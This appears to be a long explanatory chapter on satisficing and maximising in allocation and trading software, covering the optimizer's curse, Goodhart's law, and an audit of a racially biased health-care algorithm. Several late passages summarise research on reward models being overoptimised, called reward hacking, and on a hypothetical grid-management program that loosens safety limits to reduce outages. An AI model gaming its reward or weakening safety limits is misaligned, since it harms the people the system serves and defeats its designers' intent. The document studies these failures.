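| 20 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| 70 | 100 | 70 | 94 |

Hurka rejects the comparative rule because it would let someone end only 80% of a person's intense pain when they could end all of it without any sacrifice. The absolute rule seems right to Hurka for pleasure and contentment, since nobody has a duty to make a contented person ecstatic. It seems wrong for achievement, because a Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary level with little effort and would then have no duty to develop their talent further.

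The second row describes patients waiting for organs. There are too few organs, so some patients will stay far below any decent level of health whatever the program does. The absolute rule then requires the largest improvement available, as maximising does.

### Bradley's objection

Declining a chocolate bar is harmless, but *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006) argues that satisficing also permits people to step in and make things worse. Its argument against the absolute rule has four steps.

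1. The rule sets a level $n$ and counts an act as right if its outcome is worth at least $n$, or if no available act does better.
2. Suppose that an outcome worth more than $n$ will come about if the agent does nothing.
3. The agent can intervene so that the outcome is worth exactly $n$.
4. The intervention passes the test in step 1, so the rule permits it, even if it helps nobody and the agent has no reason for it.

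A comparative rule has the same fault. If an act is right whenever it comes within $n$ of the best, the agent may destroy up to $n$ of value for no reason. Slater retells an earlier example from Tim Mulgan. A runaway trolley is carrying ten people towards a cliff. Mary could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, whose body would fall in its way. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, which is roughly 90% of the best result, so a rule that requires only 90% permits it.

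The same thing can happen in software. Suppose a liver is on its way to a patient who would gain 12 years of life, and the program's threshold is 8 years. If the program diverts the liver to somebody who would gain 8, it still meets the threshold.

Bradley also considered a version, based on a suggestion by Garrett Cullity, that permits a good-enough outcome only when every better one would leave the agent worse off. This rules out pointless interventions. But any loss to the agent counts, so the agent would be allowed to block a large benefit to other people to avoid a trivial loss.

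### Replies that excuse only a burden

Rogers (2010) starts from that last version in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*. Rogers calls it gratuitous to prevent good for no reason, and inappropriate to prevent it for too weak a reason. To rule out both, Rogers excuses the agent from doing the best only if doing so would take a "comparatively significant" sacrifice, or would not be appreciably better given the effort involved. For example, somebody relaxing on a bench needn't walk to a snack stand for the small pleasure of a candy bar. But if the effort is minimal, even a modest improvement counts as appreciable.

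This deals with Bradley's cases and also with Mulgan's, since Mary sacrifices little by pushing the sandbag. But Rogers has no precise test for which sacrifices are significant. A programmer would have to supply one by deciding how much loss to one person offsets how much gain to others. That decision sets a weight in an objective, so the program would again be maximising, but with a broader score. Turri (2005), in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, observes that people's intuitions about what morality requires become fuzzier once doing better takes an appreciable personal sacrifice, so a designer shouldn't expect people to agree on the weight.

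Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, offers a cleaner rule. Let $U(a)$ be the value of an act's outcome, $b(a)$ the burden on the agent, and $X$ the greatest burden that morality can demand. An act $a$ is permissible only if

$$U(a)\ge U(a')\ \text{for every available}\ a'\ \text{with}\ b(a')\le\max\{X,\,b(a)\}$$

Chappell's rule requires an agent to do at least as much good as they could by bearing a burden of up to $X$. If the agent chooses to bear more than $X$, they must do as much good as possible with that larger burden. In a case by Joe Horton that Slater uses, two children are about to die in a collapsing building, and a passer-by can save one or both only by letting their own arms be crushed. If that is too much to demand, the passer-by may walk away, but the rule forbids saving only one child because saving both would be no greater burden.

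Chappell measures burdens by willpower rather than by loss of welfare. Giving away a large part of your savings takes a lot of willpower. If you had already transferred the same amount while sleepwalking, choosing not to reverse the transfer would take less, though you would lose just as much money. Selfish people can't use this as an excuse, because $X$ is the effort that a particular person needs to act with adequate concern for others, so it is higher for a selfish person.

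The rule always rules out choosing a worse option when a better one adds no burden, because the better option is always part of the comparison. It does less well when the better option adds only a little burden. Slater changes Horton's case so that saving the second child also means catching a cold. Saving both children is now slightly more burdensome, so the rule permits saving only one. Chappell agrees that doing a little good is never permissible when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, so the rule fails by Chappell's own standard.

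One of Slater's repairs compares each act with others that take roughly the same effort. But a donor may feel that any gift from £50 to £99 takes about the same effort, and that £100 takes more. The repaired rule would then let the donor give £99 to save one child and buy some toys, when another pound would save a second child. Repeating the comparison at each new level fixes this, but it can raise the demand on the donor in small steps until it is enormous. A more promising repair divides the extra good by the extra effort, but it still excuses someone who hates Bob so much that walking to the sandbag instead of the gun would take immense willpower.

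Neither reply does much to justify designing software that stops early. Comparing two numbers is no burden to a matching program. Any burden falls on somebody else, such as the coordinator who makes the phone calls or the hospital that pays for the computing, and the designer can include it in the objective.

### Settling for a reason, or because it is enough

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that the two sides have partly been discussing different attitudes. Some people want the best but accept less because pursuing it conflicts with something else, such as a right they would violate or a family tie. Tucker calls this motivated submaximisation, and most philosophers accept that it can be appropriate. Others accept less because they are aiming only for a certain amount of the good. Tucker counts only this second attitude as satisficing in the strict sense, and thinks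 that most of its supposed defenders, including Slote, have defended something closer to the first.

Both definitions assume that the chooser knows every option and how they rank. A chooser without this knowledge can appropriately take the best option they know of, if it is good enough. If they could wait for more offers, waiting is another option to evaluate.

In Tenenbaum's version of the house sale, a seller can reasonably accept $150,000 even though a better offer would probably come, because waiting brings anxiety and uncertainty. But if one buyer writes down two offers, of $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one is irrational. The first seller settles for less money but may still be maximising once peace of mind counts too.

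Tucker defends strict satisficing against Bradley's charge that it involves acting for no reason. Suppose a person can choose between a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being and one with 9,000,001. The 9,000,000 units are a reason to choose the first life, and so to reject the second. This answers the charge as worded, but it doesn't explain why the person may ignore the extra unit. To explain that, Tucker needs a further principle: the fact that an option is better always justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only when the alternative isn't good enough. Tucker shows that this principle is coherent but doesn't argue that it is true, and describes the result as a kind of stalemate.

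Even if the principle is true, it may not help a designer. In Tucker's main example, people pass up an improvement in their own lives, which they may be entitled to do, but an allocation program would be passing up an improvement on a patient's behalf.

Most engineering uses of satisficing don't need this principle at all.

| Design | Reason for accepting a lower score | Needs strict satisficing? |
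|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable quote for a bond | Each further request costs money | No |
| Testing unfamiliar prices until one passes | The program doesn't know which is best | No |
| Choosing a plan that holds up if the forecast is wrong | Protection against error | No |
| Meeting a stock target at the lowest cost | Money matters as well as availability | No |
| Refusing to post fake orders | A constraint forbids it | No |
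| Taking the lower of two known, reliable scores when nothing else differs | It passes the threshold | Yes |

A design can move into the last row while it runs. A pricing program may settle on an acceptable price, and the data it already has may later show that another price is reliably better. If nothing is lost by switching, only the controversial view can justify staying. The designer won't see the problem in the satisficing regret, which is zero for both prices. The share-selling program with only two plans to compare had the same problem, because only the certainty of the price could have justified its quick sale, and its threshold didn't measure certainty.

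### An adequate organ match and a better one

Suppose a program is allocating a donated liver. It checks patient A first and finds that A would gain 9 years of life, above its threshold of 8. Patient B would gain 12, and B's score is already in memory, so comparing the two takes almost no computation. Assume that the scores are accurate and cover everything the designers care about.

Both the threshold and a rule requiring 75% of the best match would let the program stop at A. Rogers and Chappell would both require B, because choosing it takes no sacrifice or extra effort. Slater's objection doesn't apply either, because the sacrifice and effort are zero, not just close to zero. A's 9 years are a reason to choose A, but B's 12 years are a stronger reason of the same kind. The program should choose B, because the only remaining defence of A is Tucker's unproven principle, which is not enough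 to justify giving up three years of a patient's life.

The scores were already supposed to account for fairness, including any argument that A and B have equal claims and that three years shouldn't decide between them. That argument also supports a lottery between the two rather than giving the liver to whoever the program checked first.

Now suppose that the program hasn't found B yet. Searching further would take time, and the delay would damage the liver enough to cost its eventual recipient one year. If the search has probability $p$ of finding a patient who would gain 12 years before that loss, and the program can otherwise return to A, searching is worth

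$$12p+9(1-p)-1=8+3p$$

This exceeds 9 only if $p$ is above one-third. Below that, stopping at A is the best choice on the information available, so it needs no special moral defence. If continuing would only require one more phone call from a coordinator, that burden does very little to excuse stopping. One call is a small effort compared with three years of life, and a hospital can employ another coordinator if the calls are too much for one person.

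An unreliable score is a weaker reason for choosing the lower-scoring patient than it seems. Suppose that patients gain 8 years on average and that the program's errors justify moving every estimate halfway back to that average. A's estimate becomes 8.5 and B's becomes 10, so B still comes first. The order changes only if B's score is much less reliable than A's. If B's records are so incomplete that the estimate should move four-fifths of the way back, while A's should move only a tenth, B's becomes 8.8 and A's 8.9, so choosing A means choosing the higher estimate. Errors that affect both patients equally can still make a long search less worthwhile, because they reduce its likely gain.

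Finally, suppose that the hospital has already promised the liver to A. The promise is a different kind of reason from years gained, and the designer has to decide how to treat it. If breaking it counts as a harm, for instance because patients would stop trusting the service, the designer can assign a penalty for doing so. A penalty equal to 4 years would keep the liver with A, but the liver could still go to a patient who would gain 14 years. If the promise is a constraint, A keeps the liver whatever anyone else would gain. Either approach can justify choosing A without strict satisficing. But the promise can't excuse a program that had earlier skipped a comparison that took no extra work, so the program should finish comparing the scores it already has before anybody phones A.

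## Why a maximised measure comes apart from the good it stands for

The argument for giving the liver to patient B assumed that the program's scores were accurate and covered everything the designers cared about. Real objectives rely on proxies, which seldom meet either condition. A proxy can closely match the good for ordinary options but be wrong about the highest-scoring option, which is the one a maximising program picks. This can happen because the top score is largely due to luck, because the proxy leaves out something valuable, or because people change their behaviour once the score decides what they get.

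### The best-looking option is partly the luckiest

The highest of several estimates tends to contain a large upward error, as with the Kenyan households predicted to gain most from a grant. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option therefore tends to disappoint, even when each estimate is right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its estimate. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

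$$\hat v_w-v_w\ \ge\ \hat v_b-v_b$$

because $w$ has at least as high an estimate as $b$ and no higher a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since each estimate is right on average, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

The table shows the size of the effect when all the options are equally good and their errors are normal and independent.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
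|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Overestimation is worst when the options are equally good, because chance alone determines which one the program picks. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the program finds the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced the original article's figure of 0.22. Errors that the options share do less harm. If a wrong assumption raises every estimate by the same amount, the program still picks the same option.

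An inflated estimate doesn't by itself make the choice wrong. As with the two liver patients, the ranking of the options changes only if some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose a deposit earns 1% for certain, while 20 trading rules each earn nothing on average. If the estimated returns of the rules have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point, at least one rule will look better than the deposit 97% of the time. A program that maximises estimated return will then pick a worthless rule over the deposit.

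### Optimised portfolios and overfitted back-tests

Choosing a portfolio by mean and variance is especially sensitive to estimation error, because the program can bet on small differences between similar assets. Take two shares with the same volatility $\sigma$, a correlation of $\rho$, and estimated returns above cash of $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$. With risk aversion $\lambda$, the best holdings differ by

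$$w_1-w_2=\frac{\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2}{2\lambda\sigma^2(1-\rho)}$$

When the shares move closely together, $1-\rho$ is small and the formula magnifies any error in the estimated returns. Suppose the true return on both shares is 6%, but the estimates are 8% and 4%, and the correlation is 0.8. An investor whose holdings add up to 100% would put 200% into the first share and sell short 100% in the second, although equal holdings would be best. Errors of this size are common, because with a volatility of 20% a year, the gap between the two estimates has a standard error of four percentage points even after ten years of data.

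DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimising models with a rule that puts equal amounts into every asset. They tested each method on seven datasets, using data not used to choose its portfolio. No model consistently beat equal weights on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return (the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio) or the amount of trading required. They calculated that, for US shares, standard mean-variance optimisation would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

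Defenders of optimisation blamed the forecasts fed into it. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that nobody should forecast returns using only the last five or ten years of data, and that optimised portfolios beat equal weights when the forecasts are more sensible. An article in Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, objected that equal weighting ignores "essential investment knowledge". Other researchers stopped forecasting returns and minimised only variance, because errors in estimating average returns harm a portfolio more than errors in estimating variances and correlations.

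These objections show that optimising can work with better inputs. But the inventors of a new rule can often choose datasets on which it wins, so a published winner may be the luckiest of many attempts. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison and reached the conclusion in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

The same problem affects back-tests, which try out a trading strategy on past prices. Over $y$ years, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt y$. If a fund tests 45 unrelated worthless strategies on five years of data, the best will show a ratio of about 1, which many investors would find attractive. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proved that a fairly small number of trials can produce impressive results, and pointed out that analysts rarely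 report how many they ran. According to *The GT-Score* (2026), the best of many trading rules is probably a false discovery unless the test accounts for how many were tried.

*VST* (2026), a study of automated trading research, reports a selection effect in its own results. Its system picked 20 of 852 portfolios, and those 20 had Sharpe ratios between 1.50 and 1.98 on the development data. The study's headline figure for the 20 was a median of 0.71, compared with −0.23 for all 852, and *VST* warns that even 0.71 is probably too high. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, since 47 of the portfolios beat the best result expected from pure noise.

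A strategy can disappoint even if it wasn't chosen from a list of candidates, because fitting its parameters to past data also fits them to noise. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) calculates what fraction of the original Sharpe ratio remains on new data, and finds that weak strategies lose the most. In 2016 Thomas Wiecki and colleagues compared 888 trading algorithms from an online platform and found that the Sharpe ratio in the back-test explained less than 2.5% of the differences in later performance.

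### Leaving out something that matters

A proxy can leave out part of the good even when it is measured perfectly, so better data would fix estimation error but not this problem. Suppose a benefits office divides ten staff between deciding claims quickly ($s$ staff) and checking them carefully ($c$ staff). The true value of its work is $\sqrt s+\sqrt c$, so each extra person adds less to a task the more staff it already has. The office's program, however, maximises only speed.

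| Staff on speed | Staff on care | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first, the program improves the office by moving staff to a neglected task. After five moves, each further one does more harm than good. Almost two-thirds of the total loss comes from moving the last checker, because a single checker does far more good than a tenth person working on speed. Anyone who watched only the first few moves would see the proxy and the true value rise together.

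*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this pattern into a general result. In its model, people value $L$ features of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent them from having unlimited amounts of everything. The program's objective rises with some of these features and does not depend on the rest.

If such a program settles on a final state, every ignored feature must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the program could reduce an ignored feature and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

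That minimum may not be terrible. In the benefits office, care can't fall below zero staff, so true value can't fall below 3.16. If the value of care were its logarithm instead, total value would fall without limit as care approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising any incomplete objective can push true value below any chosen level if an ignored feature can fall far enough and the states that are both possible and good enough form a bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second condition holds, for example, if each feature becomes less valuable relative to the resources it uses as its amount grows, and some further technical conditions are met.

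Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If none of the four can fall below zero, a program rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or wellbeing, for a total of about 14.1.

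An incomplete objective can still help for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of resource. They prove that small improvements in the proxy raise true value if the proxy covers the most sensitive features and the program doesn't waste resources. When the benefits office has two staff on speed, one more person there adds about twice as much value as one more in checking. The gains become equal when each task has five staff, and beyond that point the objective no longer covers the most sensitive feature.

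The theorem doesn't apply if the ignored good needs none of the same resources. For example, a program that chooses the cheapest way to print letters doesn't need their wording in its objective, because printing decisions don't affect the wording. But trading programs affect things their rewards leave out. A reward based only on profit, for instance, doesn't penalise a program for keeping prices high alongside its rivals.

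### When people respond to the measure

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He was writing about central banks, which had seen a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy and quantities such as incomes and interest rates. When they tried to use this relationship to steer the economy, banks and their customers changed how they borrowed and saved, and it broke down.

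Most people know the idea in a later form, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The later wording also covers lucky estimates and omitted values, while Goodhart's own point was narrower and depended on people reacting to the policy.

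Colombia's poverty score is a well-documented case. From the mid-1990s, local officials interviewed households about their housing, possessions, schooling and work, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Families below a cut-off, usually 47 points, could receive subsidised health insurance and other benefits. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied the scores of millions of people in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). In the early years, the number of households at each score changed smoothly around the cut-off. After officials learned the formula in the late 1990s, many households scored just below 47 and far fewer scored just above it. Real poverty couldn't have produced such a sharp drop at exactly that number. Camacho and Conover linked it partly to local politicians, who could gain votes by making families eligible.

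People also changed how they used their phones to earn more when Björkegren and colleagues tied payments to phone use in an experiment in Kenya. Togo's cash scheme used phone records from before anybody knew they would affect payments, so it might become less accurate if the government kept using the same formula.

The harm depends on who can change the measure and how much it costs them. Suppose a benefit is worth 300 dollars and hiding enough wealth to lower the score by one point costs a typical household 20 dollars in effort and risk. A household up to 15 points above the cut-off can gain by cheating. A household with a relative in the office might pay only 5 dollars a point, so it could gain from up to 60 points above. The scheme would then favour the well connected over the poor. A threshold does not prevent this, and the Colombian cut-off made cheating easier to plan because families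 and officials knew exactly how many points they needed to lose.

If a school can raise its score only by teaching better, trying to raise the score helps its pupils. Problems arise when it is easier to change the measure than to produce the good it stands for.

Traders also respond to measures. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 published methods of predicting which shares would do well. Returns from these methods were on average 26% lower than originally reported in the period between the end of the original study's sample and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first fall gives an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck. McLean and Pontiff attributed the additional fall to investors who read the research and traded on it, which moved prices and removed much of the profit.

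### Extreme errors and strong optimisation

A good proxy can fail under a long search even if nobody cheats. Developers of chatbots meet this problem with reward models, which are programs trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton selected or trained more and more strongly for high predicted reward, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human judgements. The true reward rose at first, then levelled off or fell while the predicted reward kept rising.

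*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) called this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the same analysis allows for steady improvement or immediate decline under other conditions. The outcome depends largely on how the errors behave at the highest scores.

A few extreme errors can matter a lot. In an invented example, a charity's program picks one project from a list. The projects' true benefits are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The program's figures are exact for 999 in every 1,000 projects, but the remaining figure contains a typing error that adds thousands of points.

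| Projects searched | Chance that the list contains an error | Average true benefit of the project chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 65.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 72.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61.9 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50.0 |

With 10,000 projects, the program does no better than choosing at random, even though its data are almost perfect. It always picks a project with a typing error, and typing errors are unrelated to benefit. Searching about 150 projects would give the best result.

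Errors can also be of other kinds. Suppose good options worth 1 and bad options worth 0 are equally common, and the program scores each option at its true value plus an error. A score of 10 could come from a good option with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The table shows which is more likely.

| Type of error | Odds at a score of 3 | Odds at a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 12 to 1 for good | 13,000 to 1 for good |
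| Laplace: each extra unit is 2.7 times rarer | 2.7 to 1 for good | 2.7 to 1 for good |
| Heavy-tailed: probability density falls with the cube of the error | 3.4 to 1 for good | 1.4 to 1 for good |
| Normal, but twice as large for bad options | 1.2 to 1 for bad | 700 billion to 1 for bad |

Normally distributed errors become rarer so quickly as they get larger that a very high score almost certainly comes from a good option. Heavy-tailed errors become rarer slowly, so an error of 10 is nearly as likely as one of 9, and an extreme score is little evidence that the option is good. If the worst options also have the largest errors, a very high score suggests a bad option.

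*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these results for a program that picks the highest-scoring of $N$ options, assuming that true values lie within fixed limits. With independent errors, the true value of the program's pick approaches the best possible as $N$ grows if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they follow a Laplace distribution, and falls back to the average if they are heavy-tailed. When errors are largest for low-value options, even normal errors can make the pick end up worse than a random choice.

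They also tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing computer code. In one of these, the highest-scoring of the 32 answers was right 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random. Choosing among more answers might have produced more such failures. In their simulations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, performance was still rising at 512 options, although the mathematics shows that it must eventually fall.

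How heavy the errors are relative to the good also matters, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains. If a few options really are enormously better than the rest, as with investments in new companies, a very high score is more believable. Earlier theory mostly assumed that errors have nothing to do with true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption. Let $a$ be the variance of the good, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ the covariance between them. If both are normal, and the good varies more than the error, the average good among options scoring above a high level $m$ is about

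$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $c=0$ and an error variance half that of the good, two-thirds of a very high score comes from the good itself. The correlation between score and good still falls towards zero among the top scores, but the good keeps rising with the score, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. They also construct a strong case, in which large heavy-tailed errors tend to go with low true values, so selecting for a high score drives the good to its minimum.

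The method of optimising matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, picking the best of $n$ answers avoids a severe failure that can occur in training, even when large changes to the program are penalised. A program that learns gradually can also get stuck without reaching an extreme score. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad answer can stall learning if its score is above the program's current average but below the best answer's.

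More data allows a program to search harder before it stops gaining. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled choosing among options with normally distributed values after seeing $M$ comparisons between pairs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values, $K$ measures how far the optimised program may depart from the original, and $p$ is the share of options relevant to a given question, the average gain is at most

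$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Raising $K$ beyond the logarithm therefore can't increase this limit. More data raises it very slowly. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. In experiments over that range, the best gains closely followed the square root of the logarithm, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments again used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

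*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a highly capable program that maximises a fixed, outcome-based objective. In one example, the program manages software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. An incompetent program would be less dangerous because it couldn't get such a change accepted.

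They proved that a safe objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what its designers want. Let $V$ be the lowest acceptable value and $q$ roughly the value that results from maximising an unrelated objective. If $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable program could bring about any particular outcome, the number of bits needed is at least

$$\frac1p\left[V\log_2\frac Vq+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right]$$

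With $V=0.5$, $q=0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, this is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The requirement becomes too large to meet only if safe outcomes are much rarer or each outcome is much harder to bring about. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a program with wide powers, since a full description of one outcome might take terabytes. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or only about a group of similar ones, whereas people can usually generalise further.

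The result is therefore a stronger warning about programs that can reshape their surroundings than about programs that can only schedule the sale of a block of shares. Marklund and colleagues also proved that limited optimisation of a suitable proxy can improve on the starting point. Their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), measures catastrophe against the value that would exist with no program, so a catastrophe means undoing benefits that people have already achieved.

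### When maximising a proxy is safe

Gui and colleagues' work gives an exact condition for a program that picks the highest-scoring of $N$ options. Rank all possible options by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true value at rank $u$. The average true value of the program's choice is

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As $N$ grows, the formula puts more weight on the highest ranks. If $Q$ never falls as rank rises, searching more options never makes the average result worse. This holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as options with higher scores have equal or higher true value on average.

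A proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere is safe to maximise because it ranks the options exactly as the true value does. Any proxy that preserves the true order is safe for choices between outcomes that are certain. For risky choices, the gaps between outcomes must also stay in proportion, as the umbrella example showed. Independent normal errors of equal variance are safe too, although the winner's score will still be too high. A proxy that leaves out something valuable is safe to maximise if the program can't change what is left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that in this case, if the proxy measures the value of the other features correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value.

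The condition must hold for the options that exist after people have responded to the program. Colombia's score might have passed a test on households interviewed before officials knew the formula, then failed the same test on households interviewed afterwards.

By these standards, a broker's program that minimises shortfall is fairly safe if it can't manipulate the market and chooses from only a few well-understood schedules. The shortfall counts money the client actually receives, and the client can check it after every sale. A fund that picks the best of 1,000 back-tests is much less safe, because its score is an estimate and the search favours the largest overestimates. A proxy that is accurate on average may still be unsafe for a long search. When a program picks the best of 64 options, about half its choices come from the top 1% of scores, and an ordinary test sample contains very few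 of those.

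## Testing an allocation measure against real outcomes

Once an allocation program has run for a year or more, hospitals and benefit offices have records of what happened to the people it ranked. An auditor can use those records to check, in five steps, whether the program's measure tracks the good it is meant to represent.

1. Name the good that the program should serve, without mentioning the data it uses.
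2. Find a second measure of that good, preferably from a different source.
3. Compare groups of people who have the same score.
4. Recalculate the score over a longer or shorter period.
5. Rank everyone again by the second measure or the new period, and see who moves above or below the cut-off.

For step 3, let $R$ be the score, $H$ the second measure and $G$ a person's group. If the score treats groups $a$ and $b$ alike, then at every score $r$

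$$\mathbb E[H\mid R=r,\,G=a]=\mathbb E[H\mid R=r,\,G=b]$$

If $H$ measures illness and the left-hand side is larger, people in group $a$ have to be sicker than people in group $b$ to get the same score. The comparison matters most near the cut-off, where a small change in score can determine who gets help. The second measure is also a proxy, so the audit works best when the two measures are likely to be wrong for different reasons.

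### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used. The researchers had its scores, inputs and objective, which outsiders rarely see, along with records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

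The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The aim was to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year. It did not use race as an input.

As a second measure of need, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions.

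| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly equal costs, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong. But Black patients at the cut-off had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients at the cut-off. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

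The score could predict cost accurately and still misjudge need because the hospital system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost 1,801 dollars less a year on average. Suppose each condition leads to 2,000 dollars of care in one group but only 1,500 in another that finds it harder to see a doctor. An accurate prediction of 6,000 dollars then means three conditions in the first group and four in the second. More data on costs would not remove this difference.

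Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, possibly because they were treated late. The count of conditions may understate the difference in need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor can have unrecorded illnesses.

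### Changing what the algorithm predicts

The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital shouldn't expect a new algorithm to produce the same change. The simulation used health data that became available only after the algorithm had scored the patients. As described, it also swapped patients in only one direction, so sick White patients below the cut-off stayed there.

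In a more practical test, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label, which is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. They tested the algorithms on the one-third of the data they had held back. The table shows how much of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
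|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The patients selected this way accounted for 41% more of the illness and 27% less of the total cost, but almost as much of the avoidable cost. These care programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so the hospital would have given up little of the potential savings.

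Doctors' judgement did not make up for the wrong label. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After seeing these results, the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the maker on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were continuing this work without pay and hoped to include the improvement in a future version. The 84% comes from a trial on stored records, so a hospital using such a tool still needs to compare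 groups among its own patients.

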